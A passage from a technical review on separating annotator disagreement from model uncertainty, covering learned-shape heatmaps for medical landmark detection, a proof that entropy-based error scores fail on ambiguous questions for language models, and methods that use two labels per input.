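Ansari and colleagues' remedy is to collect more data wherever the estimate of either uncertainty is high and see which uncertainty goes away. That is reasonable when a simulator supplies the data, but with X-rays it would use up the labelling effort that separating the two uncertainties was supposed to direct.

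### A heatmap with a learned shape

Thaler and colleagues apply the idea to heatmaps. Instead of fixing a round target blob in advance, they let training choose its length, width and angle for each landmark. For a mark at y, the target at pixel x is

h(x) = γ / (2π σ₁σ₂) · exp(−½ (x − y)ᵀ T⁻¹ (x − y)).

T is the covariance of the blob, σ₁ and σ₂ are its long and short axes, and γ, set to 100, fixes the total brightness. The blob moves from image to image with the mark, but T is the same for every X-ray in the training set. The loss for one landmark is

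(sum over pixels of the squared difference between output and target) + α σ₁σ₂.

Training adjusts T and the network's weights together, so the blob changes towards a shape the network can draw while the network learns to draw it. If the network can find the edge of the chin but not the position along it, a long thin blob gives a lower loss than a round one.

Without the penalty α σ₁σ₂, training could bring the loss close to zero in a useless way. The squared pixel values of the target blob sum to γ²/(4π σ₁σ₂), which shrinks as the blob grows. The target could therefore spread until it was almost black everywhere, and the network could match it by outputting a black image.

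The penalty prevents this, but it also limits how large the blob can become. In the extreme case, annotators scatter so widely that the network can do no better than a black image. The loss is then γ²/(4πA) + αA, where A = σ₁σ₂, and it is lowest at A = γ/√(4πα). With the published α of 5, that is 12.6 square pixels, or about 0.9 mm². If the network can do better than a black image, the best A is smaller still. The annotators' ellipse for L2, on the lower jaw, has a σ₁σ₂ of 2.73 mm², so under the published formula the blob could not have grown to match it. Thaler and colleagues interpret the learned blob as the annotation uncertainty of the whole dataset, but its size depends partly on a constant unrelated to the annotators.

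For a new X-ray, they fit a Gaussian to the network's heatmap. The Gaussian's centre is the predicted landmark, and its covariance is their estimate of the annotation uncertainty for that image. The Gaussian can be larger than the blob and can vary between X-rays.

### The learned spread against eleven annotators

The 100 X-rays with eleven marks per landmark allow a direct comparison. The table gives the product of the two axes in mm².

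| Landmark | Annotators | Fitted to the predicted heatmaps | Learned target blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, tip of the chin | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| L2, on the lower jaw | 2.73 | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| L3, on a bone edge inside the skull | 2.34 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| L4, tip of the incisor | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| L5, a distinct point in a low-contrast area | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The fitted ellipses match the direction of the annotators' spread well. On the chin, the fitted ellipses lie at 37° on average and the annotators' at 39°, and the long axis is 2.8 times the short one, against 2.6 for the annotators. On L2, the fitted angle is −57° and the annotators' is −44°. The order of the landmarks by ellipse size is also nearly right, with only L3 and L5 swapped.

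The sizes themselves are much less accurate. The annotators' ellipses vary tenfold in size, but the fitted ones vary only about threefold. The fitted spread is half the annotators' spread on L2 and little more than a third of it on L3. Experts disagree most at these two points, so a clinician who relied on the fitted ellipses would be falsely reassured there. On the chin and the incisor, the fitted spread is 70% too large.

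Part of the mismatch comes from the target blob. The best possible heatmap is the label distribution blurred by the blob, so its covariance is the blob's covariance plus the scatter of the labels. On the incisor, the blob accounts for nearly all of the fitted size. Subtracting the blob's covariance should give a better estimate of what the network has learned. On the chin, this leaves a variance of 0.50 mm² along the edge and 0.04 mm² across it. Thaler and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed round blob, and the same subtraction leaves the same variances, so the remainder evidently does not depend on the shape of the target.

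But the remainder probably doesn't measure disagreement, because the model in this comparison trained on the mean of the eleven marks. Averaging eleven independent marks divides their variance by eleven, so the labels had lost most of the disagreement that the method was supposed to learn. The next table shows the sum of the variances along both axes, in mm². The last column is the model's mean squared distance from the average of the eleven marks. All the figures are approximate because they come from published averages.

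| Landmark | Annotators | Left in the averaged labels | Fitted heatmap minus blob | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| L2 | 7.08 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 2.60 |
| L3 | 5.10 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| L4 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| L5 | 2.42 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

On every landmark, the remainder is at most half the annotators' variance but larger than the variance left in the labels. The excess most likely comes from the network's uncertainty about the average position, since a network trained on squared error spreads its heatmap over all the positions that remain plausible. On L2, L3 and L5, the remainder is within a factor of two of the network's squared error. On the chin it is three times the error, and on the incisor a few large misses dominate the error. So in this test the width of the heatmap probably measures the network's uncertainty more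 than the annotators' disagreement, although Thaler and colleagues present it as aleatoric.

The match in direction does not show that the network has learned the annotators' disagreement either. The chin's smooth edge makes it hard for both people and networks to place a point along it. A network that could not locate the average position would produce a streak along the jaw even if all the annotators agreed.

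Dropout is supposed to measure the model's uncertainty, but its estimates were very small. When Thaler and colleagues took the peak of the heatmap from each of 20 runs, the scatter of the peaks on L3 had a product of only 0.06. This corresponds to a variance of roughly 0.2 mm², compared with a squared error of about 1.46 for the same dropout predictions. They regard the small scatter as a failure to capture annotators' disagreement. It also fails to capture the model's error, which an epistemic estimate is meant to do.

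A fairer test would train the same network on one randomly chosen mark per image, subtract the blob from its heatmaps, and compare the remainder with the full spread of the eleven marks. Salari and colleagues trained on random single marks, and their model's spread followed the annotators' spread much better than it did with averaged marks. However, they measured the scatter of dropout runs, not the width of the heatmap.

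### Landmark models since 2025

The hip study by Clement and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. Their network learned from the reference expert's marks alone, so the ten clinicians' marks provide a separate check on its spread. The target blobs have a standard deviation of only one pixel, so they add little to the width of the output. They trained the network with a likelihood loss over pixels, for which the best heatmap is the distribution of the labels, blurred by the blob. To get a distribution of hip angles, they drew one point from each of the four landmark heatmaps, computed the angle and repeated this 10,000 times.

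The average angles from the model and the clinicians correlated at 0.90. The widths correlated at only 0.53, so the model's width accounts for about 28% of the variation in the clinicians' width. Clement and colleagues also defined a confidence for each scan, the share of the angle distribution that lies within 5.58° of its mean. The model's confidence correlated at 0.52 with the same measure from the clinicians' marks, and at 0.70 with the clinicians' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 5. On this evidence, the model's width is a better guide to how hard clinicians find a scan than to how far apart they put their marks.

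The model's confidence was close to zero on three scans. All three showed severe dislocations, and in each the heatmaps of two landmarks overlapped. A line through two points that almost coincide can point in any direction, so a modest spread in position became a very large spread in angle. Clement and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases in the training data may be partly responsible. If so, some of that spread was epistemic, and more scans of dislocated hips would reduce it.

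*CheXmask-U* (Cosarinsky, Gaggion et al., 2026) provides uncertainty estimates for the landmarks that outline the lungs and heart on 657,566 chest X-rays. Its network turns each X-ray into a Gaussian distribution over compressed descriptions of the anatomy. The uncertainty at each landmark is the standard deviation of its position across 50 samples decoded from that distribution. On 255 images that two experts had marked, this uncertainty correlated with the model's error at 0.59 for one expert and 0.60 for the other. It also picked out unusable images, such as those of other body parts, with an AUROC of 0.98.

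These results support using the spread as a warning signal, but not as a measure of how much annotators disagree. The network trains on squared error, and random variation in its output always increases the expected squared error, even where annotators disagree. This loss alone would therefore push the spread to zero. A second loss term prevents this by pulling the distribution of descriptions towards a standard Gaussian. Cosarinsky and colleagues report that the spread nearly vanishes when the weight on this term is very low, so the weight partly sets the size of the spread, much as α does for Thaler and colleagues' blob. Cosarinsky and colleagues had two experts' marks on 255 images and could have compared the spread with the distance between the experts' marks, but they report only how the spread relates to error.

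Other recent landmark models report both parts. *Automated C-Arm Positioning via Conformal Landmark Localization* (Arrabi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) predicts how far to move an X-ray machine to reach each of 14 landmarks. It adds a variance learned with the Gaussian loss to the variance of 20 dropout runs, then calibrates the total by conformal prediction. On patients held out from training, it divides each error by the predicted variance and finds the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. It uses that value to set the radius of a sphere around each new prediction. With the paper's best network, the spheres contained the true position 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%.

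That figure is not evidence for the split, because conformal prediction gives about the right coverage on average even when the uncertainty score is useless. The calibration compensates with larger spheres. The loss also multiplies log σ² by a constant β, and repeating the derivation with β included gives an optimal variance of (y − f)²/β. Halving β would therefore double the aleatoric part with the same data. Arrabi and colleagues tested only the total uncertainty, on simulated X-rays.

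*Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues, 2026) tests the two parts separately. Its model converts 20 points on a moving skeleton into 43 anatomical landmarks. The dropout variance had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the error in each frame. The learned variance correlated much more weakly, and adding it to the dropout variance brought no improvement. Keeping only the 10% of frames with the lowest dropout variance cut the average error by 34%, to 16.8 mm.

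Learning the variance also made the model less accurate. The average error rose from 21.1 mm for the original network to 25.5 mm after further training with the Gaussian loss, and training with that loss from the start gave even worse results. Learned attenuation is a plausible cause, because predicting a large spread on difficult frames reduces the penalty for errors on them.

Pace and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be enough for quality control in this task. The task favours that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge, because the skeleton points contained little noise. They came from motion-capture recordings rather than from people marking images, so there was no disagreement between annotators for the learned variance to capture.

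## The view that a model's predictions cannot reveal the split

A long, thin heatmap on the chin can mean that annotators disagree or that the network cannot find the point, and the data from eleven annotators did not show which. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that no score computed from a prediction alone can tell the two cases apart. They study language models, where the ambiguous targets are questions with several correct answers, but the proof applies to any model that outputs probabilities.

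### Epistemic uncertainty as a measured error

Instead of calculating both kinds of uncertainty from the models' own outputs, Tomov and colleagues compare a model's prediction p with the label distribution p* itself:

cross-entropy = entropy of p* + KL(p*‖p).

The cross-entropy is the model's average log loss, where the log loss on each answer is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Even a perfect model would have an average loss equal to the entropy of p*, so that part is aleatoric. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers of p* log₂(p*/p). It is zero only when p equals p*, and Tomov and colleagues call it the epistemic uncertainty.

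Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and a model gives A 90%. Its log loss is 0.15 bits when the answer is A and 3.32 bits when it is B, or 1.74 bits on average. One bit of this comes from the annotators' disagreement and 0.74 bits from the model's error. This sum has the same form as the error floor for landmarks, with log loss in place of squared distance.

This definition assumes that the type of model could in principle represent p*, so that better training could remove the whole divergence. It also equates epistemic uncertainty with how wrong the model is, whether or not the model's output shows it.

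### Why entropy works when only one answer is right

If every annotator would answer A, the entropy of p* is zero and the error is −log₂ p(A). Tomov and colleagues prove that the entropy of the prediction then follows the error, at least roughly.

High entropy guarantees high error, but not the reverse. A high-entropy prediction can't give much probability to any answer, including the right one. With two possible answers and a 50/50 prediction, the error is 1 bit whichever answer is correct.

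In the other direction it holds only on average, because a low-entropy prediction may be confidently wrong. But confident mistakes are expensive, and a model with a low average loss can't have made many. If a confident prediction is one that gives its top answer at least a probability γ, then

share of confident predictions that are wrong ≤ average loss / (−log₂(1 − γ) × share of predictions that are confident).

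When γ = 90%, each confident mistake has a loss of at least 3.32 bits. If the average loss is 0.4 bits and 80% of the predictions are confident, at most 15% of the confident predictions can be wrong. For a poor model with an average loss of 1.5 bits and only 30% confident predictions, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

This explains why entropy has done well on the usual benchmarks for language models, which mostly ask questions with one correct answer.

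### One prediction, several possible truths

A short proof shows that no score computed from a prediction alone can determine the prediction's error. For any prediction p over K possible answers, the label distribution might equal p, in which case the error is zero. Or every annotator might give the answer to which p assigns the lowest probability. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest is at most 1/K, and the error is at least log K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it, such as entropy or the probability of the top answer, is also the same.

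Two answers are enough to show what this does to entropy. All the figures are in bits.

| Probability given to A | Entropy of prediction | Error if only A is right | Error if A and B are equally right | Error if only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 6.64 |

Entropy and error fall together when only A is right, but error rises as entropy falls when both answers are equally right. Tomov and colleagues stress that the problem is that the amount of ambiguity is unknown, not that ambiguity exists. Someone who knew that every question had evenly split answers could still use entropy by treating low entropy as a sign of high error.

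The last column shows that a confident prediction can be badly wrong even without ambiguity. The second half of the proof uses a p* with no ambiguity. Ambiguity makes it possible for a spread-out prediction to have no error.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not rule out a score that ranks errors fairly well over thousands of questions if the awkward combinations of p and p* are rare. It covers only scores that depend on p alone. A score that also uses the question or the X-ray might exploit differences in how ambiguous the inputs are.

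### The same heatmap on different chins

A heatmap is a probability distribution over pixels, so the theorem applies to it directly. But the worst case is absurd for a heatmap, because every annotator would have to mark the pixel that the network rated lowest, perhaps in the black background. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) gives a result that fits landmarks better.

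Proponents of this view consider a Gaussian prediction with variance s². For any number a between 0 and s², the true value could be uncertain with variance a, and each label could scatter around it with variance s² − a. The sum of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and their variances add, so the label has variance s² whatever a is. A standard deviation of 2.5 mm along the chin gives a variance of 6.25 mm², which could be 4 mm² epistemic and 2.25 mm² aleatoric, or 0.25 mm² epistemic and 6 mm² aleatoric. Training the network to predict labels more accurately doesn't help, because both splits predict the labels equally well.

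The next table shows the error of a heatmap with that standard deviation of 2.5 mm along the edge, for four ways annotators might actually mark the chin.

| Annotators' marks along the edge | Distance from heatmap centre to average mark (mm) | KL error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of 2.5 mm | 0 | 0 |
| Scatter of 1.5 mm | 2 | 0.74 |
| Scatter of 0.5 mm | 0 | 1.63 |
| Scatter of 0.5 mm | 2.5 | 2.35 |

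In the third row, the network predicts the average position exactly, but its KL error is more than twice that of the second row, where the prediction is 2 mm off, because KL divergence penalises a wrong width as well as a wrong position. An orthodontist who uses only the predicted point would consider the second row's prediction worse. A score that fails to predict KL error might therefore still predict distance error, or vice versa.

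Bergna and colleagues note that their proof covers only one prediction for one input. Assumptions about how the noise varies across inputs, or direct supervision, could still identify the split. The Gaussian loss that Kendall and Gal used relies on one such assumption, that similar images have similar scatter.

Bergna and colleagues' own method relies on the second. A prior-fitted network trains on many artificial datasets so that it can make predictions on a new dataset without further training. It ordinarily learns only from noisy labels. Bergna and colleagues instead generate each dataset from a known function with known noise, and train one output to predict the noise-free value and another to predict the noise variance. They then use the network to choose which point to evaluate next, as is done when tuning another machine-learning model's settings. Choosing by the noise-free prediction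 alone usually gave better results than choosing by total uncertainty. The gains were clearest on tuning tasks and smaller on artificial functions.

For the chin, this would require artificial X-rays and realistic simulated annotators, and the split would be only as accurate as the simulation. Another option is to train on pairs of labels for the same image, which requires no simulator.

### What an ensemble adds

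An ensemble provides several predictions, so the first proof doesn't cover it. When there is only one right answer, high mutual information reliably indicates a large error. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so when it is high, the average must be spread out rather than concentrated on the right answer.

Tomov and colleagues show that this guarantee also fails for ambiguous targets. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Suppose three models each assign probability 1 to a different component. Mutual information is then 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. Yet if the three answers are equally common, the average prediction is exactly right. The same construction works for any ensemble, because p* could always equal the ensemble's average prediction.

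Mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's average, so it would equal the expected error if p* were equally likely to be any one of the members' predictions. In the earlier example of two models that give A 90% and 10%, the mutual information was 0.53 bits. If either model is right, the average prediction is 50% and its error is also 0.53 bits. Tomov and colleagues' counterexample works by choosing a truth that no member predicts. This disproves a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the members of a real ensemble are a fair sample of what the truth might be.

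The answer probably depends on how the ensemble members were trained. A network trained on ambiguous labels would have a very high log loss if it were certain of one answer, so five landmark networks trained on the same marks are unlikely to be sure of five different points. The members can also agree too much. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) contains a theorem that training for accurate label probabilities can destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal.

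A deeper objection is that a forecaster can be uncertain without being wrong. Suppose someone believes that a coin has either two heads or two tails, doesn't know which, and so gives heads 50%. The coin turns out to be an ordinary one. The forecast was exactly right, but only by luck, because the person didn't know what kind of coin it was. Similarly, the three models that each predict a different component have not learned the label distribution, even though their average matches it.

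*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in general terms. It defines a model's uncertainty as the expected loss under the model's own predictive distribution, which may not match reality. The reducible part of this uncertainty is how much the entropy of the prediction would fall with unlimited data. Mutual information is only an estimate of that reduction and can be far from it.

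Mutual information also responds more to conflict between models than to ignorance, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out. Someone torn evenly between "everyone says A" and "everyone says B" has a mutual information of 1 bit. Someone who finds every split from 0% to 100% equally plausible seems to know less, but has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits.

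The right standard depends on the use. Error detection is meant to find wrong predictions, so Tomov and colleagues are right to compare scores with the actual error. For deciding where to collect labels, high mutual information could be useful even when the average of the three models' predictions is correct, because new labels would show that none of the individual models is correct.

### Testing the scores on ambiguous questions

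To test the scores in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They started from two existing collections, one from Yang, Yoo and Lee's *MAQA* (2024) and the older AmbigQA. A language model reworded each question to ask for one answer, such as the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*.

Tomov and colleagues then estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They searched 65 million short passages for those containing both the answer and a keyword from the question. A second language model checked whether each passage states the fact, since a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying who founded the company. For the *Frozen* question, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, so the estimated p* is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They dropped any question that had an answer with no passages.

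This left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*, where the asterisk marks the versions with an estimated p*. The average entropy is 1.60 bits in MAQA*, about the same as for three equally likely answers, and 0.92 bits in AmbigQA*. The comparison dataset is TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer each.

The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version that had further training to follow instructions. Tomov and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the resulting distribution as p. They tested seven scores:

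- Semantic entropy is the entropy of p after this grouping.
- Maximum sentence probability is one minus the probability of the single likeliest answer.
- SAR is a form of entropy that gives more weight to the words that matter for the meaning.
- Iterative prompting measures how easily a wrong answer in the prompt sways the model, and its inventors designed it for questions with several answers.
- Two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, learn to predict the KL error from the model's internal activations.
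- Mutual information comes from treating the three models as an ensemble.

The measure is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher KL error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The table gives the range over the six models. Mutual information has only two results per collection, one for the base ensemble and one for the instruct ensemble.

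| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
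| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random, which is fair for MAQA* but too strong for AmbigQA*. It is especially fair for mutual information, which was one of the best scores on TriviaQA but is almost uninformative on MAQA*. When they tested only whether Gemma 3 12B's semantic entropy could separate large errors from small ones, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.78 on AmbigQA*, depending on the cut-off, and 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA*. They attribute the difference to the many AmbigQA* questions that are hardly ambiguous because one answer dominates.

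The scores also got worse as the entropy of p* rose, and on the most ambiguous questions several of them ranked errors in the wrong order. The table of two possible answers predicts this reversal, so the reversal supports the theory better than the overall averages do. The trend appears within the ambiguous questions, so it does not depend on a comparison with TriviaQA, which differs from the other collections in more than ambiguity.

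Larger models made the problem worse on MAQA*. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion version, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. It hardly changed on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often guesses widely because it doesn't know any of the answers, so high entropy is again a sign of ignorance. A large model that knows the answers can have high entropy because it reproduces p*. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that better models will not solve the problem by themselves.

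The probes may be an exception. On MAQA*, the linear probe did better than all five output-based scores for each of the six models, although Tomov and colleagues conclude that the internal activations hold no information about the error beyond what the prediction contains. The margin was small, and the probe had the advantage of training on the true errors of similar questions. But the impossibility proof does not cover scores based on activations, which reflect the question as well as the prediction.

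### Whether Wikipedia counts are the right target

The experiment's results depend on whether its p* is right. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies if they had unlimited training data. They repeated the counts on two other large text collections and got similar distributions. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy then scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*. The choice of text therefore matters little, but all three versions assume that a correct answer's probability should match how often it appears in text.

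They also tested the effect of noise in the counts by averaging over many distributions compatible with them. With the most noise, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. They take this as confirmation of their main finding. It could equally be a reason for caution, because random error in p* pulls any score towards 0.5. If the Wikipedia counts are noisy, the reported scores may be too low.

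*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating p* by asking questions about an invented world. In one of its three settings, a program draws a set of facts about a company and applies a fixed rule to decide whether it defaults on its debts. The program then writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of the hidden facts that would lead to default gives the exact chance of default given that memo, which is 12.3% in one example. *ProbabilityBench* can then calculate the KL error of a model's forecast without sampled outcomes.

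They also show why calibration, the usual check on probabilities, is no substitute for p*. A model that forecasts the overall default rate for every company is calibrated, because that share of companies does default, but its forecasts don't distinguish one company from another. Dai and colleagues use the exact probabilities to rate models and calibration measures. The same memos would allow a cleaner version of Tomov and colleagues' test, though with two outcomes per question instead of several.

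KL error also doesn't always match what a user would call a mistake. A model that always answers "Elsa" to the *Frozen* question is never wrong. But p* gives Anna 33%, and Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 1% to any answer missing from the 30 samples, so the model's error is about 1.3 bits. A second model names Belle, who is not in the film, half the time, and otherwise names Elsa and Anna in the right proportions. Its error is exactly 1 bit, so it scores better than the model that is never wrong.

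The instruct models gave the same answer almost every time on most questions. This lack of variation partly explains their large KL errors, and it leaves a score based on variation with little to measure. It doesn't explain the results for the three base models, where semantic entropy still scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA*.

The difficulty is smaller for landmarks, because a model that always predicts one precise point on the chin underestimates how far from that point the next orthodontist's mark is likely to be.

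### Tests that count any correct answer

Ambiguity still hurts the scores when any valid answer counts as correct, but much less. *Why Don't You Know?* compares 539 questions that have one right answer with versions of the same questions that have several, which removes most of the other differences between collections. Averaged over five models, the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy, where 0 is chance, fell from 0.589 on the single-answer versions to 0.429 on the multiple-answer versions. The ratio for the model's own stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

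The theory explains this decline. When N answers are equally good, a model that knows them all gives each a probability of 1/N, which the score counts as doubt. Wrong answers still tend to have even higher scores, so the ranking remains somewhat useful. For two of the five models, 4 and 7 of the 16 methods, respectively, did slightly better on the questions with several answers. A smaller test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, found the same general decline.

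Better ensembles show the same pattern. Mutual information might have failed on MAQA* only because three language models from different companies are a crude substitute for a sample of plausible models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five models of similar size. Its epistemic score measures how much more a model's answers differ in meaning from the other models' answers than from each other.

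Adding this epistemic score to a measure of the model's own consistency improved error detection on all ten of their tasks on average. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. The score was especially useful when a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which self-consistency can't catch. But it worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same items right (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks), and poorly on summarising news articles. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that an article can have many good summaries, so disagreement between models doesn't indicate an error. So few tasks are weak evidence for a correlation, but the same problem has appeared with a different ensemble and a different formula.

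The result that seems to contradict Tomov and colleagues most directly comes from Yang and colleagues, whose work supplied their questions. Yang and colleagues found that entropy and consistency still predict errors when a question has several answers. For six models on general-knowledge questions, the average AUROC of entropy fell only from 0.75 on single-answer questions to 0.68 on multi-answer ones. The AUROC of consistency between five sampled responses barely changed over all their tasks, from 0.787 to 0.781.

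But Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once and scored each response by the share of its answers that were correct. This removes most of the ambiguity. "Name one judge on the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*" has three right answers, while "Who were the judges?" has one, a list of three names. A model that knows the judges gives the same list each time, so inconsistency is again a sign of ignorance. The two findings are compatible, and the second suggests asking for the whole set of acceptable answers instead of just one. For a landmark, this would mean asking both annotators and the model to mark the stretch of jaw where the tip of the chin could reasonably lie.

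## The view that several labels per input make the split recoverable

A single prediction can't reveal how much of its uncertainty comes from the annotators, but a second label on the same image can. Suppose a model gives answers A and B 50% each on a large group of images. Annotators may really be split evenly on every one of them. Or they may be unanimous on every image, for A on half and for B on the rest, and the model can't tell which images are which. If two annotators label each image independently, their answers look like this:

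| Two annotators' answers | Split evenly on every image | Unanimous on every image |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 50% |
| AB | 25% | 0% |
| BA | 25% | 0% |
| BB | 25% | 50% |

Someone with only the first annotator's answers would see half As and half Bs in both cases, however many images there were. With two answers per image, ten images without a disagreement would be strong evidence of unanimity, since evenly split annotators would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 tries.

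Pairs also measure the cases in between. If annotators split 80/20 on half the images and 20/80 on the rest, 34% of the pairs are AA. In general,

share of AA pairs = (average share of A)² + variance of the true share of A between images.

Here that is 0.25 + 0.09. The 0.09 is the mean squared error of a model that predicts 50% for every image, since the true share is always 30 points away.

### Two marks on the same chin

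When two people mark the same landmark on one X-ray, the difference between their marks doesn't depend on the average position m. If the marks are independent, half the mean squared difference estimates tr Σ, the annotators' spread. Subtracting this estimate from the mean squared distance between the prediction and a mark leaves the model's squared error.

The following numbers are invented. They give two annotators' positions along the jaw, in millimetres from the model's prediction, for four ambiguous chins and four unusual jaws.

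| X-ray | Ambiguous chins | Unusual jaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3, +2 | +3, +2 |
| 2 | −3, +2 | −3, −2 |
| 3 | +2, −3 | +2, +3 |
| 4 | −2, −3 | −2, −3 |
| Mean squared distance from prediction (mm²) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half the mean squared difference between annotators (mm²) | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Left over for the model's error (mm²) | 0 | 6.0 |

The first annotator's marks are the same in both columns, so those marks could not have been used to tell the two groups apart. The subtraction is equivalent to multiplying the two annotators' deviations from the prediction on each X-ray and averaging the products. When both annotators are on the same side of the prediction, the product is positive and counts towards the model's error.

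Four X-rays would be far too few in practice. If annotators scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm and the model is nearly perfect, 200 X-rays with two marks each would estimate the model's squared error with a standard error of 0.16 mm², so typical errors below about 0.6 mm would be hard to detect. The 400 cephalograms from the 2015 competition already have two marks per landmark, but the same two radiologists made all of them, so any consistent difference between the radiologists would count as annotator spread.

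Lahlou, Jain and colleagues base a general method on this subtraction in *DEUP* (2021). They train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input, then subtract an estimate of the noise. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues note in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) that the noise estimate can come from a model trained to predict (y₁ − y₂)² for two labels of the same input. Without this estimate, the predicted error is only an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

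This approach can catch an error that an ensemble misses. In the earlier example, five networks all put the tip of an unusual jaw 2 mm too far along. Pairs of marks on many such jaws would give an annotator variance of 2.25 mm², and the remaining 4 mm² of the mean squared error would be due to the networks.

### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues build the second label into training. Each example consists of an input and two independent answers. The network predicts the first answer from the input alone, and the second from the input and the first answer together. The loss is the ordinary log loss for the pair:

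−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁).

They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which helps only a student who doesn't know the answer. If the network already predicts the label distribution exactly, the first annotator's answer is no help in predicting the second's. If it doesn't, the first answer is a clue. For answer A, their epistemic score is

V = p(A) × (p(A again, after seeing A) − p(A)).

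When annotators are evenly split on every image, seeing an A label leaves the prediction at 50% and V is 0. When they are unanimous on every image, an A label raises the prediction to 100% and V is 0.25. For the mixture of 80/20 and 20/80 images, the prediction rises to 68% and V is 0.09.

Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the mean squared gap between the predicted share and the true one, provided that the pair predictions are calibrated. They are calibrated if, among all inputs with the same prediction, each pair of answers occurs as often as the network predicts. If V is 0.002, for example, the true share is within 20 percentage points of the predicted share for at least 95% of the inputs with that prediction. The theorem holds for any label distribution and requires only two labels per input, but those labels must be independent.

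Training encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, so for yes-or-no labels Johnson and colleagues add a correction that makes the limits valid even when the model is badly calibrated. The correction uses a separate set of inputs with two labels each and multiplies the two labels' deviations from the prediction, as in the chin example. They demonstrated it on a million pairs.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labelled by at least 50 people. In a harder version, they added classes with more random labels and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the classes.

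| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Network designed to register unfamiliar inputs, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate did not change. This is strong evidence that disagreement between networks can miss errors that pairs of labels reveal.

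The test is weaker evidence that two labels per image are enough in practice. Training drew two labels at random each time an image came up, so the network could be trained on many different pairs for the same image. The result also concerns the size of the errors, not their ranking. A model that gave the same average error for every image could be well calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

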